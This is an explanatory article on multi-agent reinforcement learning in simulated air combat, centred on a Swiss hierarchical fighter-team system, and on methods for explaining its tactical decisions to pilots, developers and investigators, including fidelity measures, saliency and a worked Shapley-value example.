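# Explaining multi-agent reinforcement learning tactics in simulated air combat, and why transparency matters for military deployment

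## How teams of simulated fighters learn tactics

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several decision-makers learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each receiving rewards based on the results of its actions. In air combat research, the decision-makers are simulated fighter aircraft. Two teams fight many thousands of simulated engagements, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the learning team's behaviour to favour whatever earned more reward. The team develops tactics this way without anyone writing them in advance. Defence researchers use such teams to try out courses of action cheaply, and some see them as a basis for uncrewed aircraft that would fly alongside crewed fighters.

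Training produces a neural network, a set of numerical weights that converts measurements into actions. Even when the network wins engagements, a pilot may have no idea why an aircraft broke off from a target it seemed to have caught. Explanation methods are meant to supply the reason. Explanations matter more than usual in military use, because someone has to decide when to rely on a team of aircraft controlled this way. Judging an explanation requires knowing what measurements the network receives, what actions it can choose between, and what its designers rewarded.

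### Learning from reward

At every time step the simulation is in some state s, which covers the positions, speeds and headings of all the aircraft. An aircraft takes an action a, the simulator works out the next state, and the aircraft receives a number, the reward r. Its policy, written π, is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. Training searches for a policy with a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

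r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.995, a reward's weight halves with roughly every 138 steps of delay.

Comparing two actions means comparing consequences that may arrive much later, and the Q-value does this. Pierron and Lahire (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, define it as

Q(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗrₜ | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ],

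the return to expect on taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on (E is the average over chance events). If "attack" has a Q-value of 2 and "defend" a Q-value of 3, defending is the better choice even when attacking pays more in the next second. One classic method, Q-learning, begins with arbitrary Q-values and corrects them after every step. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the correction as

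Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

The term in brackets is the error in the old estimate, calculated as the reward just received plus the discounted best value available from the next state s′, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of this error to add to the old estimate. No table can hold an entry for every position in the sky, so modern systems use a neural network instead.

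Many air-combat systems use an actor-critic design instead. The actor is the policy. The critic is a second network that estimates V(s), the expected return from state s under the current policy. Training makes the actor more likely to choose actions that turned out better than the critic estimated. Because this kind of critic doesn't output a Q-value for each action, an analyst who wants to compare the expected reward of "attack" and "defend" has to estimate those values separately.

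### Several learners in one sky

With more than one learner the mathematical model becomes a partially observable Markov game. Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple, which in slightly simplified notation is

(N, S, {Aⁱ}, {Ωⁱ}, {Oⁱ}, P, ρ, {Rⁱ}, γ).

- N is the set of aircraft, numbered i = 1 to n, and S is the set of states.
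- Aⁱ is the set of actions open to aircraft i. One action from each aircraft makes up the joint action **a**.
- Ωⁱ is the set of observations that aircraft i can receive, and Oⁱ is the function that produces an observation from the true state.
- P gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the joint action, and ρ gives the probabilities of the starting states.
- Rⁱ is the reward function of aircraft i, and γ is the discount factor.

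Each aircraft learns to maximise its own expected return:

Vⁱ(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rⁱ(sₜ, **a**ₜ, sₜ₊₁) | s₀ = s ].

Most of the difficulty comes from the bold **a**, because each aircraft's reward depends on what all of them did. Its return therefore depends on the other aircraft's policies, which may also be changing during training. A turn that worked against opponents earlier in training can fail later because their policies have changed, even though the physics is the same. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and teammates cause it as much as enemies do.

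The aircraft also act only on local observations, not the full state. Amato shows that in the fully cooperative case, the number of possible joint policies grows doubly exponentially with the length of the task, which rules out searching through them. A policy that uses only the latest observation can also do arbitrarily worse than one with memory. For example, an aircraft without memory can't account for an opponent that has just left its view.

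When a team wins, training must also reward the aircraft whose actions caused the win, and the evidence on how to do this conflicts. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) trained two-aircraft teams in a two-dimensional simulator and tested giving each aircraft half of its teammate's reward on top of its own. This scheme did worst in evaluation of the three they compared. The more agile, rocket-armed type of aircraft earned more reward than before and the weaker type earned less, a pattern the researchers linked to "lazy agents" that rely on a partner's success.

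Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, report the opposite for pairs of F-16s in long-range combat. Aircraft trained with individual rewards pursued conflicting goals and left the formation uncovered. When the reward was summed over the team, Brazilian Air Force pilots watching recordings recognised mutual support from their own training. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of rewards was informal, and the opponents followed fixed rules in a horizontal plane. One possible reason for the disagreement, which neither study tested, is that the two F-16s were identical and ran a single shared policy, so neither was the weaker partner.

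The usual remedy for shifting opponents and limited views is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the critic receives information from all the aircraft, which steadies its estimates, while each actor receives only what its own aircraft would have in flight. The critic plays no part in execution, as the textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, so the aircraft do not need the extra information in flight. In the two-dimensional study, Selmonaj and colleagues found that this arrangement did better in three-against-three combat than a fully centralised network or fully separate learners. At the level of the commander, which hands out orders, its margin over a fully centralised network was small. Its best version won 63.7 percent of engagements, compared with 60.6 percent for the best centralised version.

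### Angles and ranges

Air combat divides into two kinds by distance. Within visual range, opponents can see each other and manoeuvre hard for a gun or short-range missile shot. Beyond visual range, they find each other by radar and fire guided missiles. The gun in the F-16 and A-4 system reaches 3.5 km, whereas a typical long-range set-up, in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026), puts two aircraft a side, with four missiles each, in an area of 200 by 100 km.

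Two angles describe most of what matters at close range. When a Blue fighter chases a Red one, the line of sight is the straight line from Blue to Red, extended past Red. The antenna train angle (ATA) is the angle between this line and Blue's direction of flight, and it is zero when Blue points straight at Red. The aspect angle (AA) is the angle between the extended line and Red's direction of flight, and it is zero when Blue is directly behind Red. Dogfighters want both angles to be zero. If ATA is zero and AA is 180°, the two aircraft are pointing straight at each other. If both are 180°, Red is on Blue's tail.

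Han, Cheng and Lv (2024), in *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight*, give the exact form. If **l** is the vector from the aircraft to its target, d its length, and **h** and **h**ₒ the unit vectors along which the aircraft and the target are heading, then

ATA = arccos(**l** · **h** / d) and AA = arccos(**l** · **h**ₒ / d).

One system for one-against-one F-16 combat adds an angle term, 180 − ATA − AA, to the reward. The term is 180 in a perfect tail chase, 0 when the aircraft are nose to nose, and −180 when an enemy is directly behind the aircraft being scored.

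### A commander and three manoeuvres

The three-dimensional system of Selmonaj and colleagues comes from the Swiss AI institute IDSIA and Armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement office. It developed from an earlier two-dimensional system by much of the same group. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2023) describes that earlier system, which had a "fight" policy, an "escape" policy and a commander that switched between them. The commander helped small teams, but in larger teams its advantage shrank and wins and losses became closer to equal. The researchers attributed this partly to the commander receiving information on only three opponents at a time.

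The newer version runs on JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator with realistic aerodynamics, and mixes the supersonic, agile F-16 with the slower A-4 Skyhawk, which handles well at low altitude. Both carry the same gun and no missiles. The gun covers a cone 3.5 km long and 8° wide, and an aircraft inside it has an 80 percent chance of being destroyed in each simulation step, or 96 percent over two steps.

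Decisions happen on two levels. On the lower level, each of three policies controls the ailerons, elevator, rudder, throttle and gun, using data on only its own aircraft and the nearest enemy. Each policy loses 5 points for crashing, leaving the map or being shot down, and 0.1 points for every shot it fires, but the three have different rewards otherwise.

*Engage* is trained to reach a good position. Its reward at each step is 0.05 × √(bₐ · bₜ · bᵣ · b_d), where each factor equals 1 at the ideal value and falls towards zero as the value moves away from it. For the aspect angle, bₐ = exp(−(AA/10°)²). For the antenna train angle, bₜ = exp(−(ATA/10°)⁴). The roll factor bᵣ has a similar form with a wider tolerance of 25°, and the distance factor b_d starts to fall only beyond gun range.

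The goal of *Attack* is a kill. It has the same position reward without the ATA factor, and a kill adds 4.5 cos(ωₜ) + 5.5, which lies between 1 and 10. The paper defines ωₜ as the ATA and describes the kill reward as higher the more the attacker comes from behind. But a gun that reaches only a few degrees off the nose can kill only at a small ATA, where the cosine is almost 1, so every kill would add about 10 whatever side the attacker comes from. Either ωₜ stands for another angle here, or the kill reward does not favor attacks from behind, and anyone explaining the policy would need to know which.

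In *Defend*, the goal is to move away from the enemy. The extra reward at each step is the change in distance to the enemy, divided by the size of the map.

The commander policy sits above these and picks one of the three manoeuvres for each aircraft in turn, using data on that aircraft, its two closest opponents and its nearest friendly aircraft. Its reward counts only kills, rescaled to between 1 and 5 points, and the 5-point penalty for losing the aircraft, so a kill with the maximum score exactly cancels that penalty. Rewards go to each aircraft separately, not to the team. An order lasts until an aircraft is destroyed or for at most 15 executions of the low-level policy. The simulator advances 0.01 seconds per step, so if one execution is one step, what the paper calls an order would last at most 0.15 seconds, much less time than anything a pilot would call a decision.

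Training goes from the bottom up. Each aircraft type has its own three low-level policies and its own commander, which all aircraft of that type share, so there are eight policies to learn. The low-level ones learn in single combat, over four levels:

1. The opponent flies to random points.
2. The opponent heads for the learner, with slight disturbances, and fires.
3. The learner fights itself.
4. The learner meets a random choice from all the policies of the third level.

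The fourth level improved both aircraft's attack policies. In single combat, the F-16's finished policy beat its own third-level version in 64 percent of engagements and lost 15 percent, while the A-4's won 56 percent and lost 19 percent. Selmonaj and colleagues then froze the low-level policies and trained the commanders in three-against-three combat, with a critic that received the full state. To update the commanders' policies, they adapted a recent algorithm, Simple Policy Optimization (SPO), to several agents (MA-SPO) and compared it with the standard multi-agent PPO (MA-PPO). Both limit how much one update can change a policy, PPO by cutting off large changes and SPO by penalising them.

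The trained commanders fought 1,000 engagements at each team size. The last three columns give the share of each order, and all figures are percentages.

| Teams | Algorithm | Win | Draw | Loss | Attack | Engage | Defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 vs 3 | MA-SPO | 90 | 3 | 7 | 76 | 20 | 4 |
| 3 vs 3 | MA-PPO | 88 | 3 | 9 | 56 | 40 | 4 |
| 5 vs 5 | MA-SPO | 87 | 4 | 9 | 77 | 18 | 5 |
| 5 vs 5 | MA-PPO | 82 | 6 | 12 | 59 | 36 | 5 |
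| 10 vs 10 | MA-SPO | 83 | 6 | 11 | 72 | 21 | 7 |
| 10 vs 10 | MA-PPO | 80 | 7 | 13 | 61 | 33 | 6 |

These results are strong, but the opposition was weak because the enemy aircraft had no commander. They had well-trained low-level policies but picked their manoeuvres at random, with a 70 percent chance of choosing attack. A single network without the two levels won none of its three-against-three engagements and lost 98 percent of them. But that network also lacked the pre-trained manoeuvres and the staged training, and the researchers chose not to test those parts separately, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the commander.

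The table of orders also shows how easily a description of tactics can go wrong. In the table, the MA-SPO commander selects attack more often than the MA-PPO commander at every team size, but the paper's text says the MA-PPO commander does, and calls it slightly more aggressive for that reason. The researchers suggest examining the distances and angles at which the commander gives each order, but leave that to other work.

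### What the simulators leave out

Like this system, eight of the 22 studies that Pierron and Lahire tabulate use JSBSim, and just over half concern combat within visual range. Splitting control into levels, as this system does, is also common. Twelve of the studies train only a single aircraft, whereas this system trains a team. The most similar system is one from 2023 by Kong and colleagues, which also uses two levels of control for a team of gun-armed fighters in JSBSim. Pierron and Lahire's table lists it under beyond visual range, but its own paper places it within visual range. This system also mixes aircraft types, which is rarer, since the surveyed studies mostly set identical aircraft against each other in equal numbers.

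Sensors are the largest omission. In the survey's table, half of the studies model no radar, and several others give each aircraft perfect knowledge of its opponents and use radar only to guide missiles. Kong and colleagues partly addressed this by limiting radar to 20 nautical miles and a restricted cone. *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also partly addresses it with a simulator, AeroJAX, that gives each aircraft a limited cone of view that tilts as the aircraft rolls and pitches. The performance of real military radars is mostly classified, which limits how accurately open research can model them. The Swiss system is one of the simpler ones. Its paper describes no radar model, and its policies use distances and angles that the simulator supplies.

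Many studies also assume perfect or nearly perfect communication between teammates, and Pierron and Lahire note that the resulting algorithms have not been exposed to jamming, dropouts or deliberate radio silence. If a commander's order depends on where a friendly aircraft is, the order may change when that position data arrives late or not at all, and an explanation based on simulations with reliable links would not show this.

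Some newer evidence on mixed forces comes from *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026), an open long-range simulator that allows different aircraft models in one engagement. Sun and Tan found this feature documented in none of the three open simulators they compared it with. They trained a policy on the F-16 alone and then let it fly other aircraft, one against one. In an F-22, the policy won 80 percent of engagements when the controller that carries out its commands suited the F-22, and none when that controller kept its F-16 settings. The same tactical command can evidently have quite different effects in different airframes, so an explanation worked out on a team of identical F-16s may not hold once an A-4 joins. Sun and Tan list the simulator's electronic warfare, communications, terrain and weather as incomplete.

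Limited computing power is the reason for many of these simplifications. JSBSim runs on ordinary processors and slows down as aircraft and sensors are added. The Lockheed Martin team in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a US contest in simulated gun combat, needed nearly a month to train its manoeuvring policies. The Swiss team, which did not simulate missiles or radar, needed 10 to 30 hours for each stage.

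### The worked engagement

The following situation is invented. It uses the rules of the Swiss three-dimensional system, but no published experiment contains it.

Three Blue aircraft face three Red ones.

- Blue 1, an F-16, is 4 km behind Red 1, with an ATA of 20° and an AA of 30°.
- Red 2 is 6 km behind Blue 1.
- Blue 2, an A-4, is 5 km from Blue 1.
- Blue 3 and Red 3 are farther away, outside the data that the commander receives for Blue 1.

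The commander orders Blue 1 to defend, not attack. Why?

On a diagram, Blue 1 looks like the attacker, and the angle term of Han and colleagues would give it 130 out of 180. The rewards of Selmonaj and colleagues are far stricter. With wings level, the engage policy would receive about four millionths of its maximum position reward, and the attack policy about one percent. Blue 1 also cannot shoot, because Red 1 is half a kilometre out of range and well outside the cone. Still, attack is the usual order. In three-against-three combat, the MA-SPO commander chose defend only 4 percent of the time.

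A pilot would probably explain the order by pointing to Red 2, which is closing in from behind. That may be right, because Red 2 is among the commander's inputs. Another pilot might say that Blue 1 is drawing Red 2 away so that Blue 2 can take the shot, but the commander gets no reward on Blue 1's account for a kill by Blue 2. The order may also be an accident of training, if this kind of situation seldom came up.

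The first answer also has a problem. The defend policy that now controls Blue 1 receives information only about the nearest enemy, Red 1, and its training rewarded it for getting away from that aircraft. Because Red 1 is ahead, turning away from it means turning towards Red 2.

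## Deciding what has to be explained, and to whom

People who ask why the commander ordered Blue 1 to defend may want to know different things. A pilot flying alongside may want to know what prompted the order, which can be answered with a list of the commander's inputs and how much each one counted. A developer may want to know which future reward makes defending look better than attacking for Blue 1. In the Swiss three-dimensional system, the only candidates are the reward for kills and the penalty for losing the aircraft.

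A mission planner may be interested in when the commander usually orders an aircraft to defend, rather than in this one order. A test engineer might ask what would have changed the decision, such as whether Blue 1 would have attacked if Red 2 had been 9 km behind it instead of 6 km. If Red shoots Blue 1 down, an investigator will want to know which aircraft affected the outcome, for example whether Blue 2 could have prevented the loss.

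An answer to one of these questions can mislead someone asking another. Suppose an analysis shows that the distance to Red 2 influenced Blue 1's decision to defend more than any other input. This doesn't mean that Blue 1 would have attacked if Red 2 had not been there, though a pilot could easily conclude that, because the other inputs may also have favoured defending.

In a two-level system, it also matters which policy the question is about. When Selmonaj and colleagues replayed engagements from their two-dimensional system, they noticed aircraft fleeing under the "fight" policy, for instance when the aircraft heavily outnumbered their opponents. They regarded this as a failure because only the commander was supposed to decide when to flee. Anyone watching would assume that the commander had ordered the escape and would look for its reasons, although the fight policy had produced the behavior.

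### Who is asking, and how long they have

The table pairs each question with the person most likely to ask it and the methods that best fit it. The times are rough.

| Question | Who mainly asks it | Time available | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this action? | Pilot flying with the team | Seconds | Attribution |
| What is the aircraft pursuing? | Developer | Days | Reward decomposition |
| What does the team usually do? | Mission planner | Hours, before take-off | Behaviour summaries, surrogate policies |
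| What would have changed the decision? | Test engineer | Hours or days, between test runs | Counterfactual explanations |
| Which aircraft mattered? | Accident investigator | Weeks or months | Counterfactuals that change one aircraft's actions |

In practice the rows overlap, and a developer will sooner or later ask all five questions.

The pilot is the hardest person to explain orders to. An order in the Swiss three-dimensional system may last no more than 0.15 seconds, which would mean at least 20 orders for each aircraft in three seconds, and nobody can read 20 explanations in that time. A pilot would need either one explanation that covers several recent orders or a good knowledge of the team's habits before take-off. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* takes the first approach with PEIM, a method that displays each agent's recent decisions and highlights the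 inputs that influenced them. But PEIM is a general framework for multi-agent systems, and a pilot would have to read its display while flying.

The Swiss research is for users who have more time. In its magazine *Inside S+T* (2025), the procurement office armasuisse describes one project that uses reinforcement learning to support decision-makers in war games and to create new tactics, and another that uses it for tactical flight training in the Swiss Air Force. War-gamers can stop the simulation, and pilots in training can review a recording afterwards. Both can therefore use explanations that take minutes to compute and read, which would not help a pilot in combat.

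People also differ in what they already know. A developer can work with the raw terms of a reward function, but a pilot probably can't. *Explainability of AI-driven air combat agent* addresses this by sorting the reward into groups that are meaningful to people, and describes two use cases where AI experts and others could evaluate and debug an agent's behaviour.

Even what usually happens is harder to explain for a team. When each aircraft decides for itself, the same starting position can lead to events in a different order, so a summary of one engagement may describe only one of several possible courses. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng point out that most explanation methods assume centralised control and do not deal with this uncertainty. For teams without central control, they offer a summary of the order in which agents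 do their tasks and where they cooperate, and separate answers to specific queries, such as when an agent will do something. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, addresses the last row of the table, which agent mattered. Both papers present general multi-agent methods that were not designed for air combat.

### Kinds of explanation

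Researchers have not agreed on how to classify explanations of reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by what they explain and how. An explanation can cover a whole policy, a sequence of events, or a single action in a given situation. For Blue 1, these would be the commander's behaviour in all situations, the half-minute in which Blue 1 turned away from Red 1, and the order to defend.

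Explanations are also commonly divided into *local* ones, which account for one decision, and *global* ones, which describe the policy as a whole. Inferring one from the other is risky. If a global explanation shows that the commander usually orders aircraft to defend when an enemy is behind them, Red 2 becomes a likelier reason for Blue 1's order, but the order could still be an exception. An accurate local explanation of that order may also apply to almost no other situation.

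The other distinction is when the explanation arises. An explanation is *built-in* (or intrinsic) if people can read the policy itself, for example because it is a short list of rules. An *after-the-fact* (or post-hoc) explanation comes from a separate analysis after training. Among the papers on readable policies, Saulières counts 54 that build a readable policy from the start and 34 that train a surrogate policy to imitate an unreadable one. Half of these surrogates are decision trees.

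Two-level systems are the largest group among the 54 built-in designs, with 20 papers. But Saulières notes that researchers originally developed such systems for better performance, and only 12 of the 20 papers focus on making the policy interpretable. The Swiss system shows why having two levels is not enough to make a system interpretable. Its commander produces a readable word, "defend", but the network that picks the word and the network that then flies the aircraft are both unreadable.

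Some after-the-fact methods require the user to know what kind of network the policy uses, while *model-agnostic* methods use only the policy's inputs and outputs. A developer can use both kinds, but a test engineer who receives a finished product from a contractor, without access to the network's weights, can use only model-agnostic methods.

### Fidelity

Every after-the-fact explanation is an account of the policy by something other than the policy, so it can be wrong. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the policy actually computes or does. For a surrogate policy g that imitates a neural policy π, the simplest measure is the rate of agreement:

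F = P( g(s) = π(s) ), with situations s drawn from a set D.

A surrogate that picks the same order as the commander in 900 of 1,000 situations has a fidelity of 90 percent on those situations.

Fidelity can be high even when an explanation is useless. In three-against-three combat, the MA-SPO commander chose attack 76 percent of the time and defend 4 percent. A surrogate that always predicted attack would have a fidelity of 76 percent. One that reproduced every attack and engage order but never chose defend would reach 96 percent, but be wrong about every order like Blue 1's. Anyone who reports fidelity should also give the rate for each kind of order and describe the situations in D. If D contains only ordinary engagements, readers can infer little from the figure about unusual ones.

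A decision tree can also match the commander's actions for different reasons. Suppose that enemies behind an aircraft tend to be faster than it, and that the commander responds to their speed. A tree that uses their position would give mostly the same orders, but would start to fail when a slow enemy came up from behind. The pilot's explanation of Blue 1's order, that Red 2 was closing in, could be wrong in the same way. It sounds right because a human pilot in that position would worry about Red 2, but it has high fidelity only if the commander's choice depends on Red 2.

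A policy that is itself a decision tree avoids the problem of imitation, because there is no second model whose decisions could differ from the policy's. The tree can still mislead people if the names in it do not match what the aircraft does.

### Explanations for air combat teams

The work closest to this subject is the Swiss group's own *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics* (Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues, 2025). The group reviews and assesses explanation methods for MARL, then adapts several of them to different simulated air combat scenarios to study how the models behave. In their view, the lack of explanations limits the use of MARL in sensitive military settings, because trust, safety and agreement with human strategies all depend on explanations. They have strategic planning and the training of military personnel in mind.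 Both uses match the two armasuisse projects and leave time for analysis afterwards.

The aim of linking AI tactics to reasoning that people understand is sensible, but fidelity is a particular concern. Pilots have names for many patterns, and a team of simulated aircraft can fly one of them without its policies computing anything like a pilot's reason for it. For example, Blue 1 may look like a decoy for Blue 2 even if their policies compute nothing like a pilot's reason for using a decoy.

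The paper appeared in the *NATO Journal of Science and Technology*. A study by Selmonaj and Antonucci on making aircraft control systems interpretable also won the Best Paper Award at a modelling and simulation symposium held by NATO's Science and Technology Organization, according to SUPSI, the Swiss university of applied sciences to which IDSIA belongs. NATO's research community evidently takes an interest in the problem, but an award can't establish whether the explanations are accurate.

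### A tool with several kinds of answer

*MIXTAPE* is open-source software that puts several explanation methods into one web interface for tactical planners, system operators and AI developers. Kitware, a US software company, developed it with Penn State University under a US Army research contract. Kitware's main complaint is that developers currently have to build their own explanation tools and move data by hand between separate programs for training, analysis and display. MIXTAPE trains the agents, stores the results in a database and lets users replay engagements, two at a time if they want to compare them.

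MIXTAPE's methods correspond to different questions in the table. Charts of each component of the reward during an engagement show what agents are pursuing, such as when they favoured reaching an objective over fighting. To show what agents usually do, MIXTAPE represents a policy as a state machine, a diagram of a few situations with arrows for the moves between them. Kitware found this particularly useful for understanding failures. To show coordination, MIXTAPE groups agents whose neural networks have similar activity. None of the tools Kitware lists is meant to show what would have changed a decision.

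Kitware built and tried MIXTAPE on the strategy game StarCraft II, and two of these methods would need care with a team like Blue. The commander's reward changes only when an aircraft scores a kill or is lost, so a chart of rewards received would show nothing when the commander orders Blue 1 to defend. Explaining the order requires an estimate of the future rewards from each action, which reward decomposition in the stricter sense provides. Similar network activity is also weak evidence of coordination when aircraft share a policy. All the F-16s in the Swiss system run the same networks, so two of them with the same observations would show the same activity even if neither affected the other.

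Kitware describes controlled user studies as part of MIXTAPE's development. The studies are meant to measure, among other things, whether users' trust is appropriate, but Kitware reports no results from them.

### What has to be settled before training

Some explanations are possible only if the developers prepared for them, starting with the reward function, whose terms limit what an aircraft can be said to pursue. If the reward contains separate terms for kills and losses, an analyst with the finished policy and the simulator can later estimate how much each one contributes. But no analysis can show that the aircraft was pursuing a goal its reward never contained. A developer who wants to say "Blue 1 was protecting Blue 2" has to reward protection and retrain the team.

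The two-dimensional system uses a readable reward. Besides points for kills and losses, its commander received 0.1 points for sending an aircraft against an opponent less than 5 km away and within 15° of its nose. It also received 0.1 points for ordering an escape when an opponent that close was pointing at the aircraft and the aircraft was facing more than 30° away. A fighter pilot could check these rules. They also improved results for commanders that used a policy shared among the aircraft. The best version won 63.7 percent of engagements with the rules and 55.9 percent without them. The effect was mixed for fully centralised commanders.

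Even so, these rules would not explain Blue 1's order. Red 1 is close enough but 20° off Blue 1's nose, and Red 2 is 6 km away, so neither order would have earned the extra points.

A reward that is easy to explain can perform worse. For their escape policy, Selmonaj and colleagues tried rewarding distance from the enemy. Aircraft that received only penalties for being shot down, hitting a friendly aircraft or leaving the map survived slightly longer. When the researchers also rewarded speed, the aircraft left the map more often. The later three-dimensional system nevertheless rewards distance in its defend policy.

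Developers must also choose the named manoeuvres early. The commander learns to use whatever low-level policies it has during training, so adding a "protect" order later means training a new low-level policy and then retraining the commander. A record of "attack the second-nearest opponent" explains more than a record of "attack", and more informative orders need not reduce performance. The researchers compared eight pairs of versions of the two-dimensional system, in which the commander either ordered an aircraft to fight the nearest opponent or chose the opponent itself. Choosing the opponent raised the share of wins in every pair, by 4.7 to 12.8 percentage points.

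The names need checking against behaviour, though. In the two-dimensional system, the fight policy sometimes fled, and the escape policy could still fire and destroy opponents, although it earned no reward for doing so. Blue 1's defend policy is another example, because it receives no data on Red 2.

Finally, developers have to decide what to record. The two-dimensional commander has a network component that carries information over from earlier steps, so two identical situations can lead to different orders if the aircraft arrived in them differently. The record must therefore include the contents of this memory as well as positions and orders. It should also include what triggered each new decision. The commander decides again after a set number of steps, but also when an aircraft is destroyed, comes within 5 km of the edge of the map or gets into a good firing position. If the trigger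 isn't recorded, an investigator can't distinguish a response to a threat from a routine update.

Selmonaj and colleagues found the differences between their commanders hard to explain, partly because the results depend on what the low-level policies do between orders. A useful record therefore covers both levels, with each aircraft's observations, order, control inputs and separate reward terms at every step, along with the policy versions. An analyst who has the original software and random seed can rerun a simulated engagement to recover missing data, but only the recording is available after a real flight.

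## Tracing a decision to what the aircraft observed

Attribution addresses the pilot's question about what prompted the order to defend by measuring how much each input contributed to the probability that the network assigns to "defend". The inputs are the commander's data on Blue 1 itself, Red 1, Red 2 and Blue 2.

Analysts can calculate how much each observation contributed to a decision from the network's gradients, from Shapley values, or from attention weights, which some networks compute as part of their normal operation. These methods measure different things, so they can give different results for the same decision.

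### Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one input changes slightly. For an input xᵢ, such as the distance to Red 2, researchers call the size of the gradient the input's saliency:

Sᵢ = | ∂π(defend | x) / ∂xᵢ |

Saliency is quick to calculate because it uses gradients, which training a neural network already requires, but the analyst needs access to the network's weights. If Red 2's distance has a high saliency, a small change in that distance would noticeably change the probability of a defend order.

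Saliency can badly understate an input that matters. Networks like the commander usually convert a score for each order into a probability with a function called softmax, and the sensitivity of a probability p to its own score is p(1 − p). This is 0.16 at p = 0.80 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. If Red 2 came so close that the commander became almost certain to choose defend, the saliency of Red 2's distance would tend to fall, even though Red 2 would be a stronger reason to defend. Saliency also depends on units. A gradient per metre is a thousand times smaller than the same gradient per kilometre, and there is no natural way to compare a kilometre with a degree.

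Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, applied saliency to a single simulated aircraft in civil airspace. The aircraft had to cross a 40 by 40 nautical mile grid without entering a circular no-fly zone in the middle. It could turn 5° left, turn 5° right or fly straight on. The network produced a Q-value for each of these actions, and the researchers took the gradient of the highest one with respect to each of six inputs. In a sample flight, the no-fly zone's coordinates had the highest saliency at steps 150 to 200, when the aircraft was passing the zone, and the distance to the target had the highest saliency after that. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as a shift in priority from safety to reaching the goal.

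That reading is doubtful because the no-fly zone has the same centre and radius throughout the task, so the gradient measures the network's response to a change that never occurred in training. The highest Q-value is also the wrong output for explaining a choice. If a small change in an input raised the Q-values of all three actions equally, that input would have high saliency but no effect on which action the aircraft took.

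A more modest use of saliency is to rank inputs. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), a paper on industrial compressed-air systems, recommends saliency for this purpose but not for explaining individual decisions in detail, for which it uses Shapley values.

### Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed these values in 1953 as a fair way to divide a joint result among the players of a game. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates them with a parliament of 100 seats in which two parties hold 49 each and a third holds 2. A vote needs a simple majority, so any two parties can pass it but none can alone. Each party's Shapley value is therefore one third, despite the difference in size.

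To explain a decision, the inputs become the players and the probability of the chosen action becomes the result. Let F be the set of n inputs and let v(C) be the probability of "defend" when only the inputs in the subset C are known. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

where the sum runs over every subset C that leaves out i, and |C| is the number of inputs in C. The second bracket is the change in probability when input i becomes known. The first is a weight, and it has a simple meaning. If the inputs are revealed one at a time, in every possible order, φᵢ is the average change at the moment when input i appears.

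Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four conditions together. In the version for policies, the shares add up to the difference between the probability with all inputs known and the probability with none known. Two inputs that always make the same difference get the same share, and an input that never makes a difference gets zero. If an aircraft follows one policy part of the time and another the rest, each input's share is the average of its shares under the two, weighted by how often the aircraft follows each.

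### The shares for Blue 1

Suppose an analyst groups the commander's inputs by aircraft, into data on Red 1 (R1), Red 2 (R2) and Blue 2 (B2), and treats the data on Blue 1 itself as always known. These invented figures give the probability of "defend" for each subset:

| Known groups | Probability of "defend" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| R1 | 0.10 |
| R2 | 0.60 |
| B2 | 0.25 |
| R1 and R2 | 0.55 |
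| R1 and B2 | 0.15 |
| R2 and B2 | 0.85 |
| All three | 0.80 |

The groups can appear in six orders. In the order R1, R2, B2, the probability goes from 0.20 to 0.10, 0.55 and then 0.80, so the changes are −0.10, +0.45 and +0.25.

| Order of appearance | Change from R1 | Change from R2 | Change from B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, R2, B2 | −0.10 | +0.45 | +0.25 |
| R1, B2, R2 | −0.10 | +0.65 | +0.05 |
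| R2, R1, B2 | −0.05 | +0.40 | +0.25 |
| R2, B2, R1 | −0.05 | +0.40 | +0.25 |
| B2, R1, R2 | −0.10 | +0.65 | +0.05 |
| B2, R2, R1 | −0.05 | +0.60 | +0.05 |
| **Average (the share)** | **−0.075** | **+0.525** | **+0.15** |

The formula gives the same result directly. For Red 2 it is

φ(R2) = ⅓(0.60 − 0.20) + ⅙(0.55 − 0.10) + ⅙(0.85 − 0.25) + ⅓(0.80 − 0.15) = 0.525.

The three shares sum to 0.60, which is the difference between 0.80 and 0.20.

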